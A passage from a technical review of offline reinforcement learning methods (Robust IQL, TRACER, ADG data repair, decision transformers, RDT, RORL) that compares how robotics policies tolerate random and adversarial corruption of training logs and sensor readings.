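If the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lower of two is on average 0.56σ below the mean. With five Q functions, the α-quantile is on average 0.90σ below the mean at α = 0.1, 0.50σ below at α = 0.25 and equal to the mean at α = 0.5. Replacing the minimum with a quantile can therefore make the algorithm more or less pessimistic, depending on α. For Hopper with false next states, where the minimum failed badly, Yang and colleagues used the median, which removes the penalty.

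### Scores and the contribution of each part

These are the averages for the main tests on medium-replay data, with one component corrupted at a time (c = 0.3, ε = 1):

| | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Score, random | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Loss from clean score, random | 31.2% | 17.0% |
| Score, adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 |
| Loss from clean score, adversarial | 46.0% | 22.0% |

Corrupted next states account for 59% of Robust IQL's gain over IQL when the corruption is random and 48% when it is adversarial. The scores and losses imply scores on clean data of roughly 72 for Robust IQL and 62 for IQL, so part of Robust IQL's lead would probably exist without corruption.

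Robust IQL also outperformed IQL in other conditions. On medium-expert data with random corruption, it averaged 95.3 and IQL averaged 81.5, with the largest gain when states were corrupted (85.7 against 55.1). In the AntMaze tests, Robust IQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4. Robust IQL scored much higher there when states, rewards or transitions were corrupted, but about the same as IQL when actions were.

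Yang and colleagues also removed one change at a time on Walker2d and Hopper. Rescaling helped with all four kinds of corruption. The quantile helped more with corrupted states and actions than with corrupted rewards and next states, while the Huber loss showed the reverse pattern. When all four components were corrupted, each at a rate of 0.2, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most. The version without the quantile still used the minimum of two Q functions, so this test measures only the benefit of replacing that minimum with a quantile, not the benefit of pessimism as a whole.

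### Could a user choose the right settings?

Robust IQL adds three settings to IQL: the number of Q functions K, the quantile α and the Huber threshold δ. Yang and colleagues searched two values of K, three of α and four of δ, or 24 combinations, and listed a separate choice for each robot and each corrupted component. They kept IQL's settings, τ and β, the same throughout.

People working with a real log usually don't know which component is corrupted and can't compare settings in a simulator, so their scores will probably be lower than the published ones.

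Luck alone could explain only a small part of Robust IQL's 16-point lead over IQL. Robust IQL's scores under random corruption have an average spread of about 4 points across four runs, so the standard error of a typical score is about 2 points. If all 24 combinations were equally good and the researchers chose the best one using the same runs they reported, its score would be about 4 points too high. The larger risk is that the combinations differ in quality and a user would pick a poor one.

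Yang and colleagues recommend K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 as general settings. They tested these values on Walker2d and Hopper with all four components corrupted, each at a rate of 0.2, varying one setting at a time. Each recommended value gave the best or nearly the best result. Robust IQL still scored well above IQL in this test, which is the most relevant one for a user who doesn't know the type of corruption.

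However, the researchers chose the recommended values on the same two robots they used to evaluate them. None of the 12 main tests with random corruption used this combination, and only four of the 12 with adversarial corruption did. A full set of single-component results with the recommended settings would show how much of the 16-point lead depends on tuning.

The type of policy may also matter. Yang and colleagues found that Robust IQL was more stable and needed less tuning when its policy was a normal distribution over actions, although the single-action policy used for the main results could do better at high corruption rates. The normal distribution may be the safer choice for someone who can't test policies.

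### Do the gains appear in other tests?

Robust IQL's results under random corruption of a single component replicate well. The policies that He and colleagues used as the starting point for online training averaged 58.4, close to the original 60.0, after two million updates instead of three million.

The results for corrupted states are less consistent. The table shows averages for the three robots in three sets of tests:

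| Tests with corrupted states | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Re-run with the original code | 34.7 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 43.2 |
| Data stored as trajectories | 28.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 | 28.1 |

In the re-run from *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Robust IQL kept a clear lead only under adversarial corruption. In Liu and colleagues' trajectory tests, it did worse than IQL under both random and adversarial corruption. It also did worse when states, actions and rewards were all corrupted, averaging 18.8 against 20.8 for IQL under random corruption and 31.4 against 41.0 under adversarial corruption.

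Liu and colleagues trained both algorithms for one million updates, which may have hurt Robust IQL more. Their results still show that Robust IQL isn't guaranteed to do better when a false state appears in two transitions, as it normally would after a sensor fault. They didn't test false next states alone, the case in which Robust IQL helps most.

### TRACER: distributions of action values

TRACER, which Yang, Wang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, replaces each Q value with a distribution of possible returns. It keeps Robust IQL's Huber loss, quantile over several models and weighted imitation.

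TRACER learns a distribution by estimating many of its quantiles, each with a differently weighted loss. For the 90th percentile, the loss gives targets above the estimate nine times as much weight as targets below it, which pushes the estimate towards a value that about 90% of the targets fall below.

TRACER also trains three small networks that reconstruct parts of each record. One predicts the action from the state, reward, next state and estimated returns, and the other two predict the reward and the state in a similar way. A further loss penalises large differences between the returns estimated from the original record and those estimated with a component replaced by its reconstruction. This discourages value estimates that rely on a detail the rest of the record doesn't support.

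The method then uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to reduce the weight of suspect records. The weight is

1 / exp(H)

where H is the entropy of the estimated returns. For a uniform distribution, exp(H) is simply its width. A record with estimated returns between 295 and 305 would get a weight of 1/10, and one with returns between 250 and 350 a weight of 1/100. In practice, TRACER first rescales the entropies within each batch, so the actual ratio will differ.

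In the published equations, this weight applies to the reconstruction losses but not to the temporal-difference loss. A corrupted next state may therefore still affect the value estimates at full weight. This could explain why TRACER scores no higher than Robust IQL when next states are randomly corrupted (56.5 against 57.6).

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether corrupted records have higher entropy than clean ones. They repeatedly drew 32 records of each kind and compared the two groups' average entropy. The corrupted group had the higher average more often as training went on, though this frequency fluctuated widely. But groups are much easier to tell apart than individual records. If the entropy of corrupted records were higher by 0.3 standard deviations on average, a group of 32 corrupted records would have a higher average than a group of 32 clean ones about 88% of the time, but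 a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 58% of the time.

High entropy can also occur in uncorrupted data. If an action in a medical log sometimes works and sometimes fails, its true returns are spread out, and TRACER would give less weight to accurate records of it.

The benefit over Robust IQL is small when only one component is corrupted, and larger when all four are:

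| Test | IQL | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component, random | 43.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| One component, adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| All four, random | 20.8 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| All four, adversarial | 15.7 | 17.3 | 20.6 |

The single-component scores for Robust IQL come from the original paper, and the gap of 1.1 points under random corruption is about one standard error. With all four components corrupted at a rate of 0.3 each, TRACER scored higher than Robust IQL in all six combinations of robot and corruption type. TRACER's average of 24.5 is still low, about 9 points above behaviour cloning. Yang, Wang and colleagues chose TRACER's settings separately for different robots and corruption types, so the objection about tuning applies here too.

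### Sharpness-aware minimisation

As described earlier, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance towards higher loss and updates the original weights with the gradient found there. The step always has the same length, ρ:

step = ρ × gradient / length of the gradient

Suppose a loss has two minima and behaves like 50w² near one and 0.5w² near the other, where w is the distance from the minimum. The loss is zero at both, but a step of 0.1 away raises it to 0.5 near the sharp minimum and only 0.005 near the flat one. The method therefore favours the flat minimum, and it needs two gradient calculations per update instead of one.

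The November 2025 study that tested this method on IQL's V network also tested it on Robust IQL's. The table averages the results for corrupted states alone and for corrupted states, actions and rewards together:

| Algorithm | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| IQL with sharpness-aware minimisation | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Robust IQL with sharpness-aware minimisation | 39.5 | 40.1 |

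IQL gains 10 to 14 points from the new update rule, but Robust IQL gains only 2 to 6. With the rule, both average about 40 overall. This suggests that the rule and Robust IQL's changes partly solve the same problem, at least for the kinds of corruption tested. The tests didn't include corrupted next states, so they don't show whether the rule could replace the Huber loss.

Robust IQL's score fell in four of its 12 tests, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. The largest drop, from 60.4 to 49.8, was on Hopper with adversarial corruption of all three components. Each test had three runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The step length, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, is another setting that would be hard to choose without a simulator.

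### Repairing the data before training

A different approach is to correct the log and then train an ordinary algorithm on it. Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (ADG), which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, corrects the log with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model trains on samples with a known amount of added noise and learns to predict that noise. It can then remove noise step by step.

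An ordinary diffusion model needs clean examples. If 30% of its examples contain errors, it learns to reproduce those errors. ADG avoids this in three stages:

1. **Find suspect steps.** ADG trains a detector on windows of 11 consecutive steps, but only after adding a large amount of extra noise. It then uses the detector to predict how much noise the middle step of each window already contained. Steps with a score above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, count as suspect.
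2. **Learn what clean data look like.** A second diffusion model, the denoiser, trains only on the steps that passed.
3. **Repair.** The denoiser replaces each suspect step with a corrected version based on its neighbours. The other steps stay as they were.

The extra noise in the first stage makes clean and corrupted examples look alike, so the detector can train on both without knowing which is which. Liu and colleagues measure the remaining difference with KL divergence. For one state dimension, it is

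½ × (ln f + 1/f − 1), with f = 1 + ι²ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)

where ι² is the variance of the corruption and ᾱ is the share of the original variance that remains after adding noise. At ε = 1, random corruption has a variance of about 1/3. The divergence is then 1.28 if ᾱ = 0.99, but only 0.02 if ᾱ = 0.5. Too much added noise would hide useful detail as well. Of the three starting levels that Liu and colleagues tried (15, 30 and 50 on a scale of 100), level 30 missed the fewest corrupted steps.

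The window matters because a robot moves very little between steps. A false torso height stands out when the heights before and after it are almost equal. Without neighbouring steps, both detection and repair were much worse. Performance improved as the window grew to seven steps and then levelled off.

The table shows average scores over 12 tasks: the three robots, each with the full dataset and with a 10% sample, three kitchen tasks and three robot-hand tasks.

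| Corrupted components | IQL | IQL, repaired data | Robust IQL | Robust IQL, repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random | 24.9 | 37.4 | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| States, adversarial | 32.2 | 37.9 | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| States, actions and rewards, random | 19.0 | 34.0 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| States, actions and rewards, adversarial | 33.6 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 39.4 |

Repairing the data adds 6 to 16 points. On repaired data, Robust IQL is only about 1 point better than IQL on average. Repair also raises the average scores of CQL, the decision transformer and its robust variant in all four rows. Liu and colleagues emphasise that IQL with repair beats Robust IQL without it, but in their tests IQL was already about as good as Robust IQL before any repair.

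Repair doesn't seem to bring IQL close to its performance on clean data, although Liu and colleagues describe the recovered performance that way. On the three full robot datasets with random state corruption, repair raised IQL's average from 28.1 to 43.0, while its clean average in Yang and colleagues' tests was above 60. Differences in training length may explain part of this gap.

Deleting suspect records is simpler than repairing them, but it did not consistently help IQL or Robust IQL. A stricter threshold didn't help either. When 30% of the states in a trajectory are corrupted, deletion discards about half the transitions. Even when Liu and colleagues used the true labels to delete every corrupted record that the detector had missed, the repaired data gave better results.

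ADG can also restore missing values. When Liu and colleagues set 30% of the actions to zero, scores on the three robots averaged 8.3. Repairing the data with ADG raised the average to 36.5, compared with 60.2 on clean data.

The method adds fairly little computing time. On Walker2d, repair took 0.78 hours and training IQL took 3.90, so repair added 20% to the training time. The method also needs less tuning than Robust IQL, because the detection threshold, window and starting noise level are the same for every dataset. The researchers chose the threshold and noise level using labels and the original clean data, but on only a few datasets. The user must still decide whether to repair the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together.

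Some features of the tests make detection easier than it might be in practice. In the tests with three corrupted components, the errors all occur in the same 30% of steps, which leaves the other 70% clean. Each corrupted step also gets its own noise, so it usually doesn't fit the steps around it. A badly calibrated sensor, by contrast, would add a constant error that leaves the trajectory smooth, and a detector that processes 11 steps at a time could easily miss the error.

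## Do decision transformers tolerate corruption better?

On small datasets, decision transformers usually tolerate corruption better than algorithms that learn values. On full-sized datasets, they do better than Robust IQL when states are corrupted, but worse when actions or rewards are. Two studies that share three authors report different overall rankings, probably in large part because their training runs differed in length.

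### No value target to corrupt

A decision transformer treats an episode as one long sequence:

R₀, s₀, a₀, R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t, with no discounting. The model takes a window of K steps (20 in the tests by Xu and colleagues) and predicts each action from the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier steps in the window. Training minimises the average over the window of

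‖π(earlier steps, Rₜ, sₜ) − aₜ‖²

This is the loss for behaviour cloning with two extra inputs, the recent history and the return-to-go.

In temporal-difference learning, one bad value estimate leads to others because the estimates are used as training targets. A decision transformer learns to predict recorded actions and doesn't estimate values, so a false state can distort the predictions in the windows that contain it but can't lower the value of the preceding step. Its targets can't become extreme either, since at ε = 1 a corrupted torque is at most one standard deviation from the real one. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning from a model's own estimates as a common source of instability in offline learning, which sequence models avoid.

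However, decision transformers are poor at stitching. A return-to-go counts only rewards from later in the same episode, so a better continuation in another episode doesn't raise it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the approach's central limitation. It may be one reason the decision transformer scored zero throughout AntMaze.

### What the model receives from a corrupted log

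At c = 0.3, a 20-step window contains six false states on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. Hopper's full dataset of 402,000 steps therefore has only about 300 windows with entirely accurate states, although every window is accurate when researchers test the policy. Clean training windows are too rare to explain a decision transformer's tolerance of corruption.

A model that receives the history could also learn to discount a reading that doesn't fit its neighbours, which behaviour cloning can't do because it receives only one state at a time. At least one of the last three states is accurate 97% of the time, and a Hopper's torso moves so little between steps that a recent accurate height is a much better guide than a corrupted current one.

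False rewards matter less because a return-to-go is the sum of many rewards. Suppose a Hopper earns 3 points per step and has 500 steps left, so its true return-to-go is 1,500. Random corruption lowers the expected value to 1,050, because the replacement rewards average zero, and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 214. That noise is about 20% of the expected total, while the noise in a single recorded reward is more than four times its expected value. A Hopper that falls after 100 more steps has a corrupted return-to-go of about 210, with a standard deviation of about 96, so the model can still distinguish the two episodes.

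This averaging fails near the end of an episode. With ten steps left, the noise is 30, while the expected return-to-go is only 21. The corruption also shrinks every return in the log to about 0.7 times its true size. A full episode worth 3,000 points appears to be worth 2,100, so a user who requests a return of 3,000 is asking for more than almost any episode in the log appears to have earned.

### Results on small datasets

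Xu and colleagues focused on small datasets, where they found that corruption does more damage. They used a random 10% of the episodes for the three simulated robots, 1% of the expert episodes for the Adroit hand, and the full Kitchen datasets, which are already small. HalfCheetah has only 20 episodes, each Adroit task has 50, and one of the Kitchen tasks has 19.

The table shows scores under random corruption at the usual rate and scale, averaged over tests with false states, false actions and false rewards:

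| Algorithm | Robots (10%) | Kitchen | Adroit (1%) | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7.9 | 3.6 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| Robust IQL | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| BC | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 31.1 |
| Decision transformer | 21.2 | 33.6 | 80.6 | 45.1 |

The decision transformer scores almost 16 points higher than Robust IQL overall, but nearly 90% of that lead comes from Adroit. The Adroit data come from an expert, which favours any method that copies actions, and plain behaviour cloning also beats Robust IQL there by 20 points. On Kitchen, the decision transformer and Robust IQL score about the same. The 10% robot datasets test tolerance better, because copying everything in them gives a poor policy. On those datasets, the decision transformer scores about 50% higher than Robust IQL.

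Some of the decision transformer's advantage is probably unrelated to corruption. On Adroit's relocate task, where the hand moves a ball to a target, behaviour cloning scores 36.1 with corrupted rewards, which is also its clean score because it doesn't use rewards. The decision transformer scores 71.8 with the same corrupted rewards, which suggests that it is simply better at imitation.

Xu and colleagues also gave Robust IQL's policy the same transformer network and left its value networks unchanged. Its scores improved considerably, especially on Adroit, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from the policy network rather than the absence of value targets. The same change didn't help UWMSG, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble, probably because its policy follows unreliable Q functions.

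### Is it the history, the model size or the return-to-go?

Xu and colleagues varied each of these on the robots and on Kitchen:

- **Model size.** More transformer blocks (the repeated layers of the network) improved scores on both.
- **History.** Longer windows helped on Kitchen, but the robots did not show the same trend.
- **Return-to-go.** Removing it hurt the robots more than Kitchen.

The researchers attribute the difference to the rewards. Kitchen rewards are sparse, so the return-to-go carries little information and the model relies on history, whereas the robots earn a reward at nearly every step. The explanation fits the decision transformer's average of 44.6 on Kitchen under reward corruption, its best result on those tasks. Noise of up to 30 points must swamp Kitchen's sparse rewards, but this does little harm to a model that barely uses them.

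Yang and colleagues credit the decision transformer's good scores with false states to its use of past states instead of a single one. Those scores came from the robots, where longer windows should have helped if this were the main reason, but they did not. A short window may already contain enough accurate states, since three are usually enough, but neither study tests this. It is also unclear whether larger models tolerate corruption better, because their gain on corrupted data would have to be greater than their gain on clean data.

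### Adversarial actions

On small datasets, the decision transformer is weakest against adversarial action corruption, averaging 22.1 compared with 38.5 under random noise. On Kitchen it scores 5.4, slightly below Robust IQL's 8.0.

The decision transformer's loss function makes it vulnerable to corrupted actions. As in behaviour cloning, the squared error pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which the attack shifts. The return-to-go can't reveal the false actions, because it still reflects the actions that the robot really took. Having no value target protects the model from false values, but it still learns from the false actions because the recorded actions are its training targets.

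### The robust decision transformer

Xu and colleagues designed the robust decision transformer (RDT) to address this and other weaknesses. It predicts rewards as well as actions, so it does not learn only from actions that may be corrupted. It also adds three techniques.

**Embedding dropout** protects against corrupted inputs. The model converts each state, action and return-to-go into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, RDT sets a random 10% or 20% of those numbers to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropping whole states worked less well, apparently because corrupted trajectories contain less redundant information. Dropping half or more of each embedding also lowered scores.

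**Gaussian weighting** reduces the influence of labels that the model predicts badly. If δ is the distance between the predicted and recorded action, the record's weight is

exp(−βδ²)

Suppose 70% of the torques recorded near some posture agree, and an attack has moved the other 30% by 1.0 in the same direction. A model trained with ordinary squared loss would predict a torque 0.30 away from the correct one. Gaussian weighting with β = 1 reduces the error to about 0.19. With β = 10, it almost eliminates the error, because the false records get almost no weight. The researchers used β = 1 on the robots and 30 on Kitchen. The method assumes that false labels are harder to predict than true ones, so it would also suppress a good action that is rare in the data.

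**Iterative correction** changes the dataset itself. RDT tracks the mean and standard deviation of its prediction errors. From halfway through training, when the error for an action is unusually large, RDT replaces that action with its own prediction. It can do the same for rewards, after which it recalculates the returns-to-go.

The published rule flags a record as "unusually large" if z = (δ − μ) / σ is greater than ζσ, with ζ set to 5 or 6. The cut-off is therefore ζσ standard deviations above the mean, which is easy to misread as ζ. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and ζ = 5, for example, the cut-off is only one standard deviation above the mean. A cut-off of five standard deviations would miss most of the corruption, since at most 1 in 26 values in any dataset can be that far above the mean, and 30% of the records are false.

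By the halfway point, 80% to 90% of the flagged actions were corrupted. The corrected actions moved steadily closer to the true ones.

These are the averages for the nine small datasets:

| Corrupted component | Decision transformer, random | RDT, random | Decision transformer, adversarial | RDT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 46.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
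| Rewards | 50.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Average | 45.1 | 57.8 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

RDT doubles the score under adversarial action corruption, where Gaussian weighting and correction should help most. The gain with corrupted states is smaller, about 8 points. RDT doesn't correct states, and experiments support that choice. When the researchers made a decision transformer predict states too, scores fell on Kitchen and Adroit, and using those predictions to correct the data also lowered performance. A Kitchen state has 60 dimensions and an action only nine, so states are much harder to predict.

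In ablations on three tasks, each technique helped by itself, though predicting rewards without the other techniques made results worse when the rewards were false. The combination worked best. Gaussian weighting seemed to contribute most, particularly with false rewards, but it does much less for an ordinary network. Under random corruption, behaviour cloning averaged 33.7 with the same weights and 31.1 without them.

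RDT takes only about 5% longer to train than the decision transformer and needs less tuning than Robust IQL. Xu and colleagues chose its settings for each group of tasks instead of each dataset. But they chose them separately for corrupted states, actions and rewards, and in the single-component tests they corrected only the component they had corrupted. Someone with a real log usually wouldn't know which component was corrupted.

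RDT also outscored the decision transformer and Robust IQL on two simulated tasks outside robotics. On an energy-storage task, RDT earned an average reward of 39,034, compared with 37,032 for the decision transformer and 29,654 for Robust IQL. On a trading task, RDT earned 434, Robust IQL 372 and the decision transformer 362.

### Why do two studies disagree?

On the full robot datasets, Yang and colleagues report an average of 46.0 for the decision transformer and 60.0 for Robust IQL under random corruption. Xu and colleagues report 48.9 and 47.0, respectively.

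Those averages don't cover the same tests. A decision transformer has no separate next state, so Yang and colleagues entered its scores for false states a second time as its scores for false next states. The table leaves out next states:

| Corrupted component | Decision transformer, Yang and colleagues | Decision transformer, Xu and colleagues | Robust IQL, Yang and colleagues | Robust IQL, Xu and colleagues |
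|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 51.1 | 42.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 |
| Actions | 20.7 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 57.8 |
| Rewards | 60.9 | 52.3 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Average | 44.2 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 47.0 |

The studies agree that the decision transformer does better with corrupted states and that Robust IQL does better with corrupted actions and rewards. They disagree about the size of the gaps, and so about the average. Robust IQL's lower scores account for about three-quarters of the change in the overall gap between studies. The rest comes from the decision transformer's much higher score with corrupted actions, partly offset by its lower scores elsewhere.

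Shorter training probably explains most of Robust IQL's drop. Xu and colleagues trained it for one million updates instead of three million. After comparing its learning curve under corrupted actions with the one in the original paper, they concluded that it may need more training to converge on the full datasets.

Storage format can affect only the tests with false states, where the newer study's use of trajectories put Robust IQL at a disadvantage. The scores fit this explanation. Robust IQL scored 42% lower than in the older study with false states, 20% lower with false actions and 14% lower with false rewards. The older study arguably favoured Robust IQL, because a false state corrupted only one of its transitions, whereas in the decision transformer's sequence it corrupted both the end of one step and the start of the next. Neither study trained Robust IQL for three million updates on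 trajectories with false states, which would be a fair test.

Neither explanation accounts for the decision transformer's results with false actions. On Hopper it scores 15.5 ± 0.7 in the older study and 63.2 ± 5.6 in the newer one. On Walker2d the scores are 10.3 and 59.0. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Storage format can't be responsible, because both studies gave the decision transformer whole trajectories and used the same formula for the noise.

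Overfitting is a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues trained the decision transformer for 100,000 updates with a batch size of 64 windows. Yang and colleagues report training their baselines for three million updates with a batch size of 256. If those baselines included the decision transformer, theirs processed 120 times as many windows. A transformer given 20 steps of history can recognise individual passages of the log, so with enough training it could memorise the false action that goes with each passage instead of averaging out the noise.

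Overfitting would explain why scores were low only in the tests with corrupted actions, since actions are the only labels the model learns to reproduce. It would also explain why HalfCheetah's scores were similar in the two studies (36.3 and 35.1). A HalfCheetah can't fall, so slightly wrong torques lower its score less. Xu and colleagues observed a decision transformer overfitting to corrupted actions, and Gaussian weighting reduced the problem. But nobody has tested whether overfitting caused the low scores. Evaluating a decision transformer at intervals during a three-million-update run would show whether its score with corrupted actions collapses.

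Model settings are harder to assess because the older paper's implementation notes cover IQL and Robust IQL but don't describe the transformer. The newer study used three transformer blocks and a 20-step window. Both groups built on the same open-source library, CORL, so a basic difference in the algorithm is less likely. A smaller model or a shorter window might have lowered the older study's scores, but it should also have lowered them with corrupted states and rewards, where the older study scored higher.

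The higher score with false actions looks more representative. Liu and colleagues later corrupted states, actions and rewards together at random, and their decision transformer scored 53.0 on Hopper and 51.0 on Walker2d. Those scores would be very hard to reach if false actions alone reduced it to 15.5 and 10.3. Replacing the older score for false actions with the newer one would raise the decision transformer's average in the older study from 44.2 to 54.8, about 6 points below a fully trained Robust IQL. RDT averaged 53.3 on the full datasets in the newer study, so it doesn't clearly beat a fully trained Robust IQL there either.

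### How dataset size and quality change the ranking

Every method loses ground when 90% of the episodes are missing, but sequence models lose less. These are average scores for the three robots under random corruption, all from Xu and colleagues:

| Algorithm | Full data | 10% of episodes | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 31.0 | 7.9 | 26% |
| Robust IQL | 47.0 | 13.7 | 29% |
| BC | 26.6 | 9.1 | 34% |
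| Decision transformer | 48.9 | 21.2 | 43% |
| RDT | 53.3 | 28.0 | 53% |

Short training is unlikely to explain Robust IQL's low score on the small datasets, since the researchers found that it converged there within one million updates. Its full-data score is probably an underestimate, so the true share of that score it keeps on the small datasets may be below 29%. In tests with 20% and 50% of the robot data, Robust IQL also catches up with the decision transformer as the dataset grows.

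When a dataset has fewer records, training a value function averages out less of the error, and any error that remains spreads to the value estimates for earlier steps. A decision transformer also has fewer labels to average, but its errors don't spread this way.

Data quality has a smaller effect. Xu and colleagues also took 2% samples, each about 20,000 transitions, from datasets recorded by a mediocre policy and by an expert. On the mediocre data, Robust IQL averaged 35.1 and the decision transformer 34.8. On the expert data, they averaged 27.6 and 32.3. RDT led on both, with 42.0 and 44.1. Robust IQL and the decision transformer scored lower on the expert data mainly because almost every method failed on HalfCheetah. A small sample of expert behaviour contains few mistakes, so it offers few examples of how to recover from them.

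Even on expert data, the component mattered. With false rewards on Hopper, Robust IQL scored 89.5 and the decision transformer only 49.5.

### Later tests

Liu and colleagues compared the same methods on 12 tasks in 2025, the nine small datasets and the three full robot datasets. The last two columns show scores after their diffusion models had repaired the data:

| Corrupted components | IQL | Decision transformer | RDT | Decision transformer, repaired data | RDT, repaired data |
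|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random | 24.9 | 45.0 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| States, adversarial | 32.2 | 46.2 | 51.3 | 60.4 | 57.6 |
| States, actions and rewards, random | 19.0 | 32.7 | 51.8 | 41.0 | 55.7 |
| States, actions and rewards, adversarial | 33.6 | 47.8 | 41.7 | 54.1 | 49.3 |

Without repair, the decision transformer beats IQL by 14 to 20 points in every row. The top row is weak confirmation because its scores for the decision transformer and RDT are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, including the ± figures. The decision transformer also led under normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit, averaging 34.6 to IQL's 20.5 on full and 10% robot datasets with corrupted states.

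RDT's results are more mixed. It scores 19 points above the decision transformer when all three components have random errors, but 6 points below it when the errors are adversarial. About two-thirds of that deficit comes from Relocate, where RDT scores 4.7 and the decision transformer scores 54.5. The adversarial result conflicts with the earlier study, in which RDT scored about twice as much as the decision transformer under mixed adversarial corruption on Kitchen and Adroit. In the later tests, the two methods tie at 40.0 on Kitchen, and the decision transformer scores 75.4 to RDT's 51.7 on Adroit.

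The two studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues corrupted every component in the same 30% of steps and searched for the false state and action jointly, while the earlier study corrupted each component at a rate of 30%. RDT's settings may also matter, since the published settings depend on which single component is corrupted. Either way, RDT's advantage under a mixed attack isn't reliable.

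Repairing corrupted states improves the plain decision transformer enough for it to slightly outperform RDT. When states, actions and rewards all contain random errors, the plain model remains well behind RDT even after repair. RDT's extra techniques therefore seem to matter most when some actions and rewards are still wrong.

Liu and colleagues found that sequence models stop working properly when steps are missing from their trajectories, so deleting suspect steps is not a substitute for repairing them. If 30% of the steps are gone, a 20-step window covers about 29 steps of the original episode, with jumps at irregular points, whereas the test environment supplies every step in order. Deletion still leaves IQL with valid individual transitions, but a decision transformer needs the sequence intact, so replacing a false reading with a poor estimate may be more useful than leaving a gap.

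## Does tolerance of corrupted training data protect a policy from perturbed observations?

A policy that learns well from corrupted data may still perform poorly when a sensor is faulty. Robust IQL tolerates many kinds of data corruption, but its performance fell as sensor noise grew in what appears to be the only published experiment that combines corrupted training data with noisy observations. EDAC, by contrast, performs well under random sensor noise if its training data were accurate, but its performance collapses when those data contain false states.

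He and colleagues divide research on robust offline learning into training-time and test-time robustness. Training-time studies, like the experiments described so far, train a policy on corrupted data and test it under clean conditions. In test-time studies, the dataset is clean, but the policy receives false readings while it runs, without any change to the robot's true state. If a Hopper's torso is at 1.23 metres and the sensor reports 1.30, the policy picks torques for 1.30 metres and the simulator applies them at 1.23.

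### Two faults in one Hopper

Suppose a Hopper must push one way when its torso leans back and the other way when it leans forward. In this example with invented numbers, an abrupt policy switches the hip torque from 0.5 to −0.5 as the tilt goes from −0.01 to 0.01 radians, while a gradual policy makes the same change between −0.1 and 0.1 radians.

The true tilt is −0.015 radians, but the sensor reads 0.015, an error of less than two degrees. The abrupt policy applies a torque of −0.5 instead of 0.5, while the gradual policy's torque changes by 0.15. Every record in the training log may have been accurate. If so, an algorithm that is good at ignoring false records would not fix the abrupt policy.

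If the sensor works but an attacker has lowered 30% of the logged torques by 0.5, a policy trained with squared error learns torques that are 0.15 too low. Making the policy's torque change more gradually with posture doesn't help, because the records for neighbouring postures have the same error. The algorithm has to give the false records less influence instead.

Smoothness is useful only if the policy is already roughly right. A policy that always outputs the same torque is perfectly smooth, so sensor errors don't change its actions, but the robot it controls falls over.

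The errors also differ in how directly they affect the robot's actions. Training can average a false record with many others, but the policy acts directly on a false reading. If the policy receives only the current state, it has no other reading to compare it with.

### RORL: smoothing around recorded states

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) designed robust offline reinforcement learning (RORL) to handle perturbed observations at test time. They showed that CQL's values can change sharply between neighbouring states. On Walker2d, perturbing observations by at most 0.15 standard deviations substantially lowered CQL's performance.

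RORL trains ten Q functions and uses the lowest estimate in its value targets, as SAC-N does. For each recorded state s, it also samples 10 or 20 false versions ŝ from a small box around s. It then adds three terms to the training losses:

- **Policy smoothing** finds the ŝ where the policy's choice of actions differs most from its choice at s, and penalises that difference.
- **Value smoothing** penalises differences between Q(ŝ, a) and Q(s, a) for the recorded action a. If Q(ŝ, a) is higher by δ, the loss is 0.8δ². If it is lower by δ, the loss is 0.2δ². An estimate 10 points too high therefore costs 80, and one 10 points too low costs 20.
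- **Extra pessimism** lets the policy propose an action at ŝ and lowers its value in proportion to the standard deviation of the ten Q estimates.

The extra pessimism is necessary because smoothing can spread high values to dangerous states. If an upright posture is worth 300 points and a leaning one nearby is worth 100, smoothing raises the value of the leaning posture.

Yang, Bai and colleagues trained RORL and a ten-network version of EDAC on clean data from mediocre policies. They then perturbed every reading at scales from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the scores over those scales. The table shows the means for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper:

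| Perturbation at test time | EDAC | RORL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Largest change in action | 60.8 | 73.0 |
| Largest change in action, gradient search | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Lowest Q-value | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Lowest Q-value, gradient search | 28.2 | 35.4 |

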